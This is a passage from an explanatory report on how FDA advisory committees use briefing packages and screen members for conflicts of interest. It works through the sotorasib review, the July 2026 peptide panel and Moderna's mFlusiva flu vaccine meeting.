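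The statisticians combined the 19 patients with the 20 who had left at the start. They found that the trial's main result would lose statistical significance if these 39 patients had a risk of progression at least 50% lower than the rest. Whether the 20 had such a low risk remains a guess. It no longer seems far-fetched for the 19, although a lower risk of death after a doctor finds progression is not the same as a lower risk of progression.

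Amgen and FDA staff described this switching differently in their documents. Amgen stated that all 46 patients had switched after central confirmation of progression. FDA staff pointed out that this confirmation came from a separate radiologist, who gave the treating doctors a quick second opinion, not from the central reviewers whose readings determined the trial's result. A reader with only Amgen's document could easily have assumed that those reviewers had confirmed the progression.

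Deciding whether a drug caused a side effect is also a judgement. The published figures for severe side effects attributed to treatment favoured sotorasib, but its advantage looks smaller in counts of events from any cause, which depend less on a doctor's opinion. Puthiamadathil and colleagues found severe adverse events from any cause in 56% of patients in both groups, and fatal events in 7% of both. Sotorasib may still have been easier to tolerate, since fewer patients taking it needed a lower dose and docetaxel patients reported being more bothered by side effects.

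### The scans that Amgen questioned

The FDA's most surprising disclosure concerned an interim analysis of data up to October 2021. The analysis at first showed a hazard ratio of 0.80 (0.60 to 1.08), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Amgen then noticed that the analysis had censored 51 patients for starting another cancer treatment, more than it had expected. In 23 of them, all on docetaxel, the second-opinion radiologist had confirmed progression. After Amgen raised the disagreement, the company that ran the central review had its reviewers reread the scans of 13 patients. They changed 11 from no progression to progression, though elsewhere the FDA counts 12 changed readings. Each change made docetaxel look worse. The hazard ratio fell to 0.70 (0.52 to 0.93) and the p-value to 0.009, so the result was now significant.

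Under the trial's imaging rules, the sponsor was to have no input into these readings. Amgen told the FDA about the rereading in April 2022 and asked whether it could apply for approval based on the new result. The agency advised against applying and recommended that reviewers reread every scan in the trial.

In corrections to its briefing document, Amgen (2023) defended the imaging company's work as an investigation to find the cause of the disagreements and assure the quality of the data. The imaging company did conclude that a reviewer may not always have followed the reading rules. The final hazard ratio of 0.66 also came after the full rereading, so the selective one did not produce it. But at the time of the selective rereading, nobody had checked the sotorasib patients' scans in the same way, and about a dozen readings were enough to turn a failed interim result into a successful one.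 Readers who know this have good reason to be cautious about any small difference in progression-free survival.

The agency later softened some of its criticism. In a list of 21 corrections, FDA (2023) changed "violation" of the imaging rules to "potential violation" and removed a remark that investigators had been "eager to access sotorasib", but left in the account of the rereading. It gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether Amgen had asked for the changes.

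### The vote and the refusal

In *Questions* (2023), FDA asked the committee to vote only on whether the trial's result for progression-free survival, as judged by central review, could "be reliably interpreted". It did not ask whether sotorasib deserved full approval. Two members voted yes and ten voted no, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023).

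Those who voted no gave almost the same reasons as those listed in the FDA's document: the uneven dropout, the doctors' readings, the early switching and the conduct of the central review. Many also mentioned the lack of a survival benefit. Mark Conaway, a statistician on the committee, said the trial had "a large number of issues that cloud interpretation of a small observed effect," Healio reported.

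Jorge Nieva, a lung cancer specialist, voted yes. He argued that the trial had met its goal under the planned analysis and that the FDA's later analyses, though informative, did not change that. Planned analyses do deserve this respect, because a statistician who tries enough assumptions after the fact can undermine almost any modest result. But I think the majority had the better argument, because a planned analysis cannot make up for data that are missing mostly from one group.

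In December 2023 the FDA refused full approval for sotorasib and required another confirmatory trial, but it left the drug on the market. Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain learned this from Amgen's press release and, in *Sotorasib, the Poster Child for Project Optimus*, urged the company to publish the FDA's complete response letter, which was then confidential. A doctor who wanted to know what the FDA had found wrong with the trial had to rely largely on the briefing package and the record of the advisory committee meeting.

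### Two other cancer drugs

The other two examples in the Viewpoint by Jiang, Yang and Li concern possible harm to patients. One involves olaparib, a treatment for prostate and other cancers. FDA staff were concerned that its trial had mixed different kinds of patients, and identified possibly worse outcomes among those without a BRCA mutation. Jiang, Yang and Li wrote that readers could not have learned this from the published report. The FDA restricted the approval to patients with BRCA mutations.

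An average over a mixed group can hide this kind of problem, because a large benefit in some patients can outweigh harm in the others. A doctor could notice it only if a published report gave separate results for patients with and without the mutation.

Ciltacabtagene autoleucel (Carvykti) is made from a patient's own immune cells and treats multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Its makers wanted to offer it earlier in the disease. Fierce Pharma's *FDA advisers back Carvykti earlier multiple myeloma treatment despite early death concerns* reported that the FDA called the meeting because patients assigned to the treatment appeared more likely to die in the first ten months than those on standard drugs. According to the Viewpoint, the FDA's analysis also showed that more of the treated patients had died before their cancer progressed, and more had died of adverse events within 90 days of starting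 treatment. The Viewpoint linked the deaths to delays in treatment as well as adverse reactions, and said the published results had not made this clear.

The committee saw the unfavourable evidence and still voted 11 to 0 that the benefits outweighed the risks, as OncLive's *FDA ODAC Committee Unanimously Favors Benefit Risk Profile of Cilta-Cel* reported. This makes the case a useful counterpart to sotorasib. Doctors who read the same analysis could warn patients about the early months and watch them more closely.

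Jiang, Yang and Li saw a pattern in the three cases, in which a trial succeeds on its main measure and the FDA then finds important risks or flaws in the data. But they picked the cases from products that the FDA had already chosen to bring before a committee. The agency tends to call a committee when something about a product worries it, and Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation, told Craven that it had done so for only 5% to 10% of new drug approvals. The three cases therefore show what a package can reveal, but not how often packages reveal anything comparable.

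### How often other documents fall short

No one appears to have published a systematic comparison of briefing packages with journal articles, labels or trial registries. The closest evidence comes from studies that used the FDA's review packages.

In *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, Rising, Bacchetti and Bero (2008) searched journals for all the effectiveness trials in successful 2001 and 2002 applications for new kinds of drug. *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, a commentary on their work, reports that a quarter of the trials, mostly unfavourable ones, had not been published, and that articles on the rest left out a quarter of the main outcomes. Where an article differed from the FDA's account, the difference nearly always favoured the drug.

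Other comparisons are less one-sided. *Agreements and Discrepancies between FDA Reports and Journal Papers on Biologic Agents* compared results for rheumatoid arthritis drugs and found disagreement in 24 of 61 comparisons (39%). It classed 15 as favouring the FDA's version and nine as favouring the published one. Sometimes the two sources give the same numbers but different interpretations. For example, *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration, publication, and outcome* classed a trial of dronedarone, a heart rhythm drug, as equivocal based on the FDA reviewer's account and positive based on the journal article.

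In *New cancer drug approvals*, Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's reviews of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2019 to 2022 and found that reviewers had identified 213 uncertainties about the trials. The drugs' labels included only 26% of them. The researchers treated about half of the 213 as important to the approval decision because the FDA had highlighted them in its summary of benefits and risks, and the labels included 48% of those.

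The studies make it likely that packages often contain important information that articles and labels omit, since the same FDA staff write both the reviews and the agency's part of the package. However, the studies don't measure how often packages do so. A review covers the whole application, while a package covers only the issues chosen for the meeting, so it may leave out weaknesses that a review would include. But the drugs that go to a committee are often disputed, so the staff may have more to criticise.

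### Getting the analysis to doctors

Jiang, Yang and Li wanted regulators to publish their analyses through academic platforms, alongside the trial reports that doctors already read. Kesselheim called this "a natural next step" because few people know how to find the records of committee meetings. But he doubted that the FDA would do it after deep staff cuts. He thought direct outreach and short fact boxes about drugs would reach doctors better than more meetings or articles.

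Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, agreed that the FDA's analyses should reach more people but was wary of journal articles, partly because companies had not expected the agency to publish the data they submitted. He suggested that the National Library of Medicine index the FDA's review packages so that anyone searching for evidence on a drug would find them.

Ross's idea is the more practical of the two because it uses documents that already exist. As he described it, though, it would cover only approved drugs. Doctors could find the evidence on a use that the FDA had refused, as with sotorasib's full approval, only if the library also indexed briefing packages.

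### What the packages still leave out

Some omissions matter little. In the sotorasib document, the FDA blacked out the name of the company that read the scans, but readers could follow the discussion without it.

The choice of topic can leave out much more. The FDA warned in the same document that the package might not include every issue relevant to its final decision, and one such issue was the dose. The agency had required Amgen to compare the approved daily dose of 960 mg with 240 mg, but one of its 21 corrections made clear that it would not ask the committee about the results. According to Strohbehn and colleagues, the comparison involved 209 patients and found no statistically significant difference in effectiveness, but severe side effects attributed to treatment were more common at the higher dose (35.6% against 19.2%). Strohbehn and colleagues had long campaigned for lower doses,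 and Amgen drew the opposite conclusion from the same trial. Still, many patients would have considered the dose at least as important as the timing of scans, and the committee did not vote on it.

The largest omission is data on individual patients. To repeat the FDA's analysis of sotorasib, an outsider would need each patient's treatment, the date of every scan, what each radiologist and doctor concluded from it, and when and why the patient left the trial. The package instead contains totals and curves. A statistician can estimate from a printed survival curve roughly when patients progressed, but not which censored patients had refused docetaxel and which had switched to sotorasib, a distinction the FDA's tests depend on.

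One of the FDA's mistakes shows how far a reader can get without the data. In its analysis of the time between scans, the original document gave median times of 4.2 months for sotorasib and 4.3 for docetaxel, yet the FDA also wrote that sotorasib's advantage might be as small as five days. An attentive reader could have noticed the contradiction, but only someone with the data could have worked out that sotorasib's median was 4.47 months.

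Researchers can sometimes get patient data from the sponsor instead. Healio's *Some data on trials for FDA-approved cancer drugs ‘unavailable to independent scrutiny’* (2022) reported that Hopkins and colleagues studied the trials behind 115 cancer treatments approved between 2011 and mid-2021 and found that some trials' data were closed to qualified independent researchers. Babin's *Withholding individual patient data* described a proposal for more limited access from Trinquart and Stockler, who want journals and sponsors to release a core set of survival data from every randomised cancer trial, with identifying details removed. Outsiders could then check a hazard ratio, but they could repeat the FDA's work on sotorasib only if the core set also recorded why each patient was censored.

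The table compares the briefing package with the other documents on these points.

| Document | Author | Timing | Covers refused products? | Independent analysis? | Patient data open to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Sponsor | When the sponsor chooses | If the sponsor chooses | No | No |
| Label | Sponsor, subject to FDA approval | At approval | No | No separate analysis | No |
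| Journal article | Investigators, often with the sponsor | On publication, if it comes | Sometimes | Peer review, often without the raw data | Sometimes, on request |
| Trial registry entry | Usually the sponsor | From registration | Yes, if the sponsor registered the trial | No | No |
| Briefing package | Sponsor and FDA staff | Shortly before a meeting | Yes, if the FDA holds a meeting | Yes, on the issues the FDA selects | No |
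| Complete response letter | FDA | After a refusal, since 2025 | Yes | The FDA's conclusions | No |
| Review package | FDA staff | After approval | Generally not | Yes, in more depth | No |
| Full application | Sponsor | Mostly never | Yes | No, though FDA staff reanalyse it | No, though it contains them |

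## Choosing the panel and controlling conflicts of interest

The experts who know most about drug trials have often worked for the companies that run them. The FDA needs their knowledge, but a member who owns shares in the sponsor, or in its main competitor, could gain or lose money from the committee's advice. The agency screens members before each meeting because their conflicts of interest depend on which drug is under review.

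For a drug committee, staff at the drug centre first decide on the topic and the expertise it requires. The FDA's ethics office then reviews the members' finances and relationships.

### From the disclosure form to a decision

Most members serve as special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year and are subject to federal ethics law. According to GAO, each member fills in a confidential form before a meeting, listing investments, jobs, consulting work, grants and contracts linked to the topic. Members must include jobs and contracts still under negotiation, and the interests of a spouse, dependent child or business partner. For speaking, writing and expert-witness work, the form covers the previous 12 months.

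FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members disclose and do not check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. As a result, the agency may never notice if a member forgets or hides a consulting fee. Staff could compare at least the physician members' disclosures with Open Payments, the federal database of payments from drug and device companies.

Members complete their disclosure forms before a meeting, so the forms cannot show what a company will pay them afterwards. A member who hopes for a consulting contract next year does not have to declare it unless negotiations have begun.

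Ethics staff first look for a financial conflict. A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars members from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter that will have a "direct and predictable effect" on their financial interests. The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) explains the test in a complaint about a panel on peptides. Taking part can be substantial even if it does not decide the outcome, so it is no defence that a committee's vote is only advisory. The law also treats the interests of a member's employer, and of any organisation the member helps to run, as the member's own.

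Staff also consider whether a reasonable person might question the member's impartiality. This can happen without any money at stake, for example if the member has a close relationship with someone at the sponsor. Ties that ended more than a year ago can count too.

If staff find either kind of problem, the member can withdraw or the agency can exclude them; both count as recusal. If the member is not recused, the FDA needs a legal ground for letting them take part.

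| Permission | Legal basis | What the FDA must conclude | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver for a small interest | 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(1) | The interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the member's service | The type, nature and size of the interest, and the reasons for the waiver |
| Waiver for needed expertise | 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(3) | The need for the member's service outweighs the potential conflict | Same |
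| Appearance authorization | 5 C.F.R. 2635.502 | The government's interest in the member taking part outweighs the concern that a reasonable person may question the integrity of its work | Generally no details |

The FDA must publish a waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, and it also announces waivers at the start. The public can therefore learn about a member's shareholding, even a modest one, well before it sees the briefing package. It usually learns nothing about an appearance authorization, even when a member has a close relationship with the sponsor. FDA officials say that federal ethics rules generally prohibit disclosing these authorizations.

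### What the auditors counted

In its March 2026 audit, GAO examined how the FDA screened members for the opioid committees' 17 meetings. The agency issued 496 invitations, and its screening led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven appearance authorizations. About 95% of the invitations led to none of these outcomes.

GAO also collected figures for the drug centre's other committees up to September 2024. The percentages here are calculated from its counts.

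| Committee | Meetings | Invitations | Recusals | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid committees | 17 | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Oncologic Drugs (ODAC) | 26 | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |
| Pharmacy Compounding | 3 | 82 | 1 (1.2%) | 5 (6.1%) |
| All non-opioid drug committees, including these two | 107 | 2,566 | 123 (4.8%) | 51 (2.0%) |

ODAC accounts for nearly half the waivers in the last row, probably because so many cancer specialists work on company trials. These counts cover only people the FDA contacted, and staff may not invite someone whose ties they already know about, so the counts don't measure how common conflicts are among experts in general.

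Appearance authorizations are also fairly common. The FDA granted 123 across all its committees in fiscal years 2018 to 2024. GAO cites a study by Xu and colleagues that counted 201 at 385 meetings from 2008 to 2014.

The opioid committees' one waiver was for a meeting in January 2025 about an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. One member owned stock in two competing firms, worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in total. The FDA decided that the meeting needed this member's expertise and that such a small holding was unlikely to affect the advice. It noted that the two stocks made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. It posted the waiver 18 days before the meeting, three days earlier than the law required, and officials announced it at the start of the meeting.

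This looks like a reasonable use of a waiver. If the new product had succeeded and both stocks had fallen by 10%, the member would have lost at most $5,000. The comparison with the member's other investments is more debatable because it lets a rich member keep a much larger stake than a poorer one, though it makes sense to consider how much a loss would matter to the person.

### A test without published instructions

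In 2008, the FDA issued guidance that set out ten steps for determining whether a committee member had a financial conflict and whether the need for the member outweighed the conflict. The agency withdrew the guidance in 2019, intending to update it for a 2012 law and later changes in policy.

The 2012 law also required the FDA to issue guidance on interests that members disclose but that do not legally disqualify them. In July 2025, FDA officials told GAO that their draft was still under internal review. When GAO published its audit eight months later, the FDA had neither issued a replacement nor explained on its website how it was assessing these interests in the meantime. The health department, which oversees the FDA, agreed with GAO's recommendations to set a timetable for the guidance and publish the current method. The FDA's undated web list, *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents*,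 includes guidance on appearance problems and on publishing waivers, but none on identifying financial conflicts.

The public can read the FDA's reasons for excusing a conflict of interest, but cannot check a decision that no conflict exists. An agency that wanted to avoid criticism could defend a finding of no conflict much more easily than a decision to excuse one.

A 2007 law capped waivers in proportion to the number of places at meetings and lowered the cap each year. The 2012 law removed the cap. Two studies cited by GAO found that waivers for drug committee members became less common between 1997 and 2011 or 2012, and linked the fall after late 2008 to the cap. Waivers remained uncommon after the cap was removed, going to between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants a year in fiscal years 2015 to 2024.

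### Do conflicts change votes?

In a 2014 study in *The Milbank Quarterly*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined how members with waivers voted at meetings between 1998 and 2011. According to GAO's summary, members whose only financial ties were to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in its favour. A member with ties to several competing companies has less obvious reason to favour any one of them.

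The study does not establish that money changed anyone's mind. Some specialists work with a company because they already think its drug is promising, and they might have voted for it without being paid. But the FDA convenes a committee to hear independent judgement, and it gets little of that from a member whose vote it could have predicted from a list of clients, whatever the reason for the vote.

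A biased vote also does not necessarily change the result. In the sotorasib case, ten of the 12 votes went against Amgen, so one or two biased votes could not have reversed the majority. A biased member can still do harm in such a case by influencing colleagues during the discussion. The danger is much greater when several members have similar interests, especially if the rest of the committee is divided.

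### Expertise against independence

Strict exclusion can also deprive a panel of expertise. For a rare disease, most of the physicians with enough experience may have worked on the sponsor's trial, and a panel without them could misunderstand how patients fare in practice. Goozner, in *Going Back to a New Approach*, described an earlier period when the FDA was considering looser rules, and suggested that the agency might have gone too far in excluding outside experts. Peter Lurie, the former FDA official who heads the Center for Science in the Public Interest, takes a stricter view. HealthDay's *FDA scientists warn against expanded peptide access as Kennedy reshapes advisory panel* reports him saying that a reputable panel would typically exclude people with a financial interest in the outcome.

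The FDA can often avoid this choice, because a committee may need a specialist's knowledge but not their vote. The agency can invite someone with a conflict to present and answer questions, and leave the voting to members without conflicts. It could then reserve waivers for cases in which nobody else can judge the evidence competently.

The FDA invites guest speakers under looser rules than those for committee members. Guest speakers must disclose their interests to the agency, which may withdraw the invitation. If the agency lets them speak despite a conflict, they need no waiver but must state their interests at the meeting. At the 17 opioid meetings, 15 of the 22 guest speakers made such statements, and some reported consulting fees from drug companies. The FDA has not published how it decides which guests to accept.

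### Industry representatives and the public

In April 2025, the FDA Commissioner announced the removal of the non-voting industry representatives, citing low public trust and the need to avoid potential conflicts. He could not legally remove all of them, because the law requires some drug committees to include a representative of drug manufacturers.

Removing industry representatives probably does little to make the advice more independent. Everyone in the room knows whom they speak for and can discount their remarks. A voting member with an undisclosed interest is a much more serious problem.

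The rules are loosest for members of the public who speak at the open public hearing. The FDA encourages them to disclose financial ties but does not require it. At the opioid meetings, speakers made a disclosure statement in 109 of 137 presentations, and most said they had no relevant interests. Several had ties to the sponsor, which in some cases had paid for their travel or asked them to speak.

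Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* describes a larger study of public speakers, in which Leah Rand and colleagues examined 1,481 testimonies by 1,217 people at 161 drug committee meetings from 2015 to 2023. Patients and their families gave 48% of the testimonies and clinicians 21%. Of the speakers, 82% supported approval and 43% disclosed a conflict, usually money from a drug manufacturer to them or their organisation. Speakers who disclosed a conflict were 11% more likely to support the drug than those who reported none.

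Besides payment, personal experience of the drug also influenced testimony. Among patients and relatives with such experience, often from a clinical trial, 99% supported approval. They can tell a committee what living with a disease is like, but they are a poor sample of those who took the drug, because patients who died cannot testify and those who did badly are presumably less likely to. Public health advocates from organisations not devoted to a particular disease were the only group that mostly opposed approval, doing so in 72% of their testimonies.

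The researchers recommended mandatory disclosure, checks against Open Payments and organisations' tax filings, and more effort to find speakers with different views. They did not measure whether the testimony affected votes. Even if it had no effect, a reporter or investor watching the hearing could easily mistake the speakers for a cross-section of patients.

### The peptide panel of July 2026

The screening system faced a much harder test in July 2026, when the Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee met for two days to discuss seven peptides that the FDA had not approved as drugs. These are short chains of amino acids that people inject hoping to heal injuries, build muscle or slow ageing.

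The committee had to advise whether compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines for individual patients, should be allowed to make the peptides. Allowing this would mean adding them to the "503A Bulks List" of permitted ingredients (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The FDA had restricted several of the peptides in 2023 over safety concerns. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, uses peptides himself and had promised to loosen the restrictions.

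#### A new majority

Eight new members joined the committee in the months before the meeting. They formed a majority of its standing members, and seven of them had ties to peptide businesses or clinics, according to Law Street Media's *FDA’s Peptide Push Draws Questions*. Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, that earlier FDA panels on peptides had consisted of academics and researchers.

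Campaign Legal Center listed the seven members' interests in its complaint. Gabriel Alizaidy was scientific director of Maximus Health, an online seller of peptides. On 25 May, six days before he joined the committee, he wrote on the company's website that it was preparing to offer BPC-157, one of the seven peptides, if doing so became legal. In June he published an article there that advised readers to watch the committee but didn't mention that he was on it. Asare Christian had founded a clinic that advertised BPC-157 and another of the seven peptides, TB-500. Robert Harshbarger, a Tennessee state senator, was lead pharmacist at his family's compounding pharmacy, though he stated that he had no ownership interest in any pharmacy.

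The week before the meeting, RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory professionals, reported that some FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest on the new panel. Michigan Public's *Peptides get their regulatory closeup* (2026) reported that the agency added a handful of temporary voting members, mostly academics, two days before the meeting. The agency did not immediately explain why it added them.

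#### The evidence and the votes

FDA scientists advised against all seven peptides, and the agency published their review before the meeting. They found no human studies of TB-500. Five studies of BPC-157 were short and small, and tested doses that the scientists thought were probably exploratory. They worried that some of the peptides might promote cancer or cause a dangerous immune reaction. They were also not sure what they were reviewing, because products sold under the same name varied considerably in chemical composition.

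The committee nevertheless recommended six of the seven peptides. On the first day it voted 8 to 6 with one abstention (Perrone, 2026, *FDA advisory panel narrowly backs use of several peptides favored by RFK*). On the second day, only emideltide, which people take for insomnia, failed to win a majority.

No continuing or temporary member voted for any of the peptides, according to Law Street Media, so all eight votes in favour on the first day must have come from the eight new members. The choice of members decided the outcome, because if the seven of them with industry ties had recused themselves and nobody else had changed their vote, the result would have been 1 to 6.

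Those who voted yes mostly based their arguments on access rather than the trial evidence. Many Americans already buy peptides from unregulated sellers, and supporters thought licensed pharmacies would at least provide a cleaner product. Christian told reporters that the issue was "about patient access", according to Michigan Public's *FDA panel supports broadening access to peptides popular on the gray market* (2026). Elizabeth Rebello, an anaesthesiologist who voted no, replied that the committee was responding to demand created by marketing rather than solid science.

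Industry groups and some members also complained that FDA staff had left out recent studies, including some in humans. Staff said they had considered everything submitted by the deadline and would still consider new information.

The access argument deserves some weight, because a place on the list does not require the proof of effectiveness needed for drug approval, and contaminated vials bought online are a real danger. But a purer product would not resolve the scientists' concerns about the peptides themselves. The argument is also more about drug policy than medicine, and a doctor who runs a peptide clinic has no special authority on policy and has a reason to prefer one answer.

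The public hearing did little to balance the panel. Drug Topics (2026) counted 24 speakers in the first part of the meeting. Four were scientists who opposed the use of peptides, while the other 20 were physicians, chemists and people with a stake in the market.

#### Why were there no waivers?

An FDA official opened each day by announcing that the ethics office had reviewed the members' interests, including those of their employers, and found that everyone complied with the law. The agency had therefore issued no waivers. *Potentially highly-conflicted PCAC meets this week on pop peptides, but no waivers*, a post on the biologist Paul Knoepfler's blog, quotes a similar answer that the health department's press secretary gave to the *BMJ*. She said all members had gone through the usual ethics review, and that the department had dropped candidates who could not meet the requirements.

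The FDA's earlier decisions make this hard to accept without further explanation. When the same committee met in December 2024, two members needed waivers because they owned stock in companies whose pharmacies compounded drugs, and a third because her spouse held equity in a company with products in a related area. It is hard to see why those shareholdings counted as conflicts if owning a clinic that sells peptides did not. The FDA may have drawn a legal distinction between shares and a member's own job or business, but it has not published one, and because the 2008 guidance has been withdrawn, outsiders cannot tell what test it applied.

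On 13 August, Campaign Legal Center asked the health department's inspector general to investigate the members and the ethics office. The group called the FDA's failure to recuse the members or issue waivers a clear violation of the law. Its evidence shows that the FDA treated similar interests differently, but does not settle whether anyone broke the law, partly because the members' disclosure forms are confidential. Even if members left businesses off those forms, that would not fully explain the FDA's decision, because the agency's own public roster named many of the businesses.

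How the peptides reached the committee also remains unexplained. The organisations that nominated them for the list withdrew their nominations the day before the FDA announced the meeting. Harshbarger himself asked why the review was going ahead. An FDA official answered that the peptides were a priority, partly because of the "large interest" in them, but did not say who was interested.

As of August 2026, the FDA had not decided whether to follow the committee's advice. Adding the peptides to the list would require formal rulemaking, which could last into 2028, although Kennedy might be able to make them available sooner. The committee is due to consider more peptides in February 2027.

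## How a committee deliberates and votes

The FDA's vaccine committee, the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee, held a more conventional meeting on 18 June 2026, the month before the peptide meeting. It discussed mFlusiva, Moderna's flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Makers grow the viruses for most flu vaccines in chicken eggs. mFlusiva instead contains mRNA, genetic instructions from which the body makes a flu protein for the immune system to recognise. All nine members who voted supported the vaccine. Kim (2026) reported in *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023* that the committee had not reviewed a new vaccine application since 2023.

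### An application the FDA first refused

In February, the FDA had refused to review mFlusiva. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Moderna’s mRNA flu vaccine gets thumbs up from federal vaccine panel* that the FDA objected to the main trial's use of a standard-dose flu shot as the comparison. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) prefers other types, such as high-dose vaccines, for people aged 65 and over. Moderna replied that FDA officials had earlier accepted the comparison.

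Moderna and the FDA worked around the problem by splitting the application by age, as FDA's *BLA Clinical Review Memorandum* (2026) describes. For people aged 50 to 64, Moderna sought ordinary approval based on the main trial. For older people, it sought accelerated approval based on a second trial of 3,003 people, in which a four-strain version of the vaccine produced more antibodies than a high-dose shot. Moderna would have to confirm the benefit in a later trial. The FDA accepted the application on 17 February, two weeks after refusing it.

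The main trial enrolled 40,805 people and ran for one flu season. Confirmed flu illness occurred in 411 of the 20,179 participants analysed in the mFlusiva group and 557 of the 20,124 in the standard-dose group. The relative efficacy was 26.6% (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 35.4), with about seven fewer cases per 1,000 people. Everyone in the trial received a flu vaccine, so these figures measure the gain over an existing vaccine. The gain over no vaccine should be larger.

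### What the FDA staff put to the committee

The FDA published its briefing document on Tuesday 16 June, two days before the meeting. Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*, reported that agency scientists were sceptical of the evidence, but Andrew Tsai, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, called the FDA's view "balanced" and "not harsh", according to Fierce Biotech. Tsai's reading is better, because FDA staff wrote that they had found no major deficiencies in the evidence on effectiveness, and they followed most of their concerns with reasons not to worry too much.

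The FDA staff's most important concern was about people aged 65 and over. In the main trial, mFlusiva did as well in this group as in younger people, but it was compared with a vaccine that the CDC does not prefer for the older group. The antibody trial compared it with a preferred vaccine, but those results matter only if higher antibody levels mean better protection. The analysis meant to test this was still under way, so the staff left it out of the briefing document. They also warned that the antibody tests might favour Moderna, because the laboratories used viruses grown in cells and matched to its vaccine. The staff had not finished reviewing that issue either, so committee members had to judge the antibody evidence before the FDA had finished assessing it.

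The main trial had other gaps:

- It covered a single season, with only 60 cases of influenza B. The confidence interval for that type ran from −18.5% to 57.5%, so mFlusiva might have been worse than the standard vaccine against it.
- Its participants were healthier than the people likely to receive the vaccine. About 57% had a condition that raises the risk from flu, against 78% to 93% of the target population, though the definitions differed.
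- Relative efficacy was 22.3% in participants with such a condition and 32.1% in the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

The clearest safety finding was that mFlusiva made more people feel ill for a day or two. Reactions such as fever, fatigue and headache affected 58.0% of mFlusiva recipients and 32.4% of the standard-dose group. Severe reactions affected 5.5% and 0.9%, respectively.

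An excess of unexplained deaths was harder to interpret. The staff pooled four trials with almost 36,000 people in each group. In the Moderna group, 29 people died suddenly or of an unspecified cause, against 12 in the comparison group. Total deaths were nearly equal (102 against 97), so the Moderna group had fewer deaths with a stated cause (73 against 85), and the excess may partly reflect how doctors recorded causes. Only three of the unexplained deaths in the Moderna group and two in the comparison group came within 28 days of vaccination. The staff concluded that the vaccine was unlikely to be responsible, but they could not be certain because they had no autopsy results for any of the 29.

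Their argument that nearly all the people who died this way had several existing illnesses looks weaker than the rest. In the case list in the FDA reviewers' August memorandum, five of the 29 people have no relevant medical history and another ten have only one condition. The timing of the deaths and the similar totals are better reasons for reassurance.

The written document also contains a caveat missing from the staff's slides, *FDA Review of Efficacy, Immunogenicity, and Safety of mFlusiva (mRNA-1010)* (Raval and Brennan, 2026). A trial doctor had attributed the death of a 76-year-old woman with serious heart disease to the vaccine because she died on day 2 of the study. The staff called her heart disease the more plausible cause in both the slides and the document, but they added only in the document that they could not fully exclude a contribution from an inflammatory response to the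 vaccine.

### The order of the day

The agenda in FDA's *193rd Meeting of the Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC)* (2026) divided the day as follows.

| Time | Part of the meeting | Who spoke |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30–9:10 | Roll call, conflict-of-interest statement, introduction | Acting chair and FDA officials |
| 9:10–10:10 | Background on existing flu vaccines | A CDC official and an outside scientist |
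| 10:20–11:20 | The sponsor's case | Moderna |
| 11:20–12:20 | The staff's assessment | FDA reviewers |
| 1:00–2:00 | Open public hearing | Members of the public |
| 2:00–3:00 | Further questions | Committee members and presenters |
| 3:00–4:00 | Discussion and two votes | Committee members |

Members had about 100 minutes for questions over the day, but only an hour to discuss the evidence with one another and vote. That was little time for seven listed concerns, several of them technical, and a member who had not studied the package beforehand would have struggled to catch up.

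The whole agenda was open to the public. The FDA can close part of a meeting to present information exempt from public disclosure, but it had little need to here. Moderna had marked its briefing document, *mRNA-1010 Influenza Vaccine for Adults ≥50 Years Old* (2026), as available for public release, and the dispute was about trial results rather than trade secrets. A closed session would be more likely if members had to judge a manufacturing process.

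### What each side contributed

Moderna's executives presented the trial results and the burden of flu in older adults. The company has also suggested that it could update an mRNA vaccine faster than an egg-based one when the virus changes. Several committee members mentioned this as a benefit, CIDRAP reported, and Hayley Gans of Stanford spoke of "exciting ways" to improve future vaccines. The trials had not tested that advantage, and in August the FDA's reviewers still considered its clinical value uncertain.

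Public Citizen, whose lawsuit had opened these packages to the public, gave a cautious endorsement. It considered the data less certain for people over 65 but found the antibody results reassuring, and it stressed the need to confirm safety and effectiveness in older and immunocompromised people. Its statement cites the FDA's briefing document, so two days was enough time for an experienced group to use it.

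The members asked about the single season, the lack of data on frail and immunocompromised people, and the more frequent reactions, but voted unanimously for the vaccine. Flor Munoz-Rivas, a specialist in children's infectious diseases, called the results "very robust", and Stanley Perlman of the University of Iowa called the data "very convincing", according to *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel* (Alvarado, 2026).

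The FDA approved mFlusiva for both age groups on 5 August. The table lists the staff's main concerns alongside the committee's reported response and the FDA's action.

| Staff concern | Committee's response | FDA's action at approval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-dose comparison in people 65 and over | Voted 9–0 that benefits outweigh risks | Accelerated approval, with a trial against a high-dose vaccine |
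| One season; little or no data on frail and immunocompromised people | Asked about both, then voted yes | Two-season trial; other gaps left to later studies |
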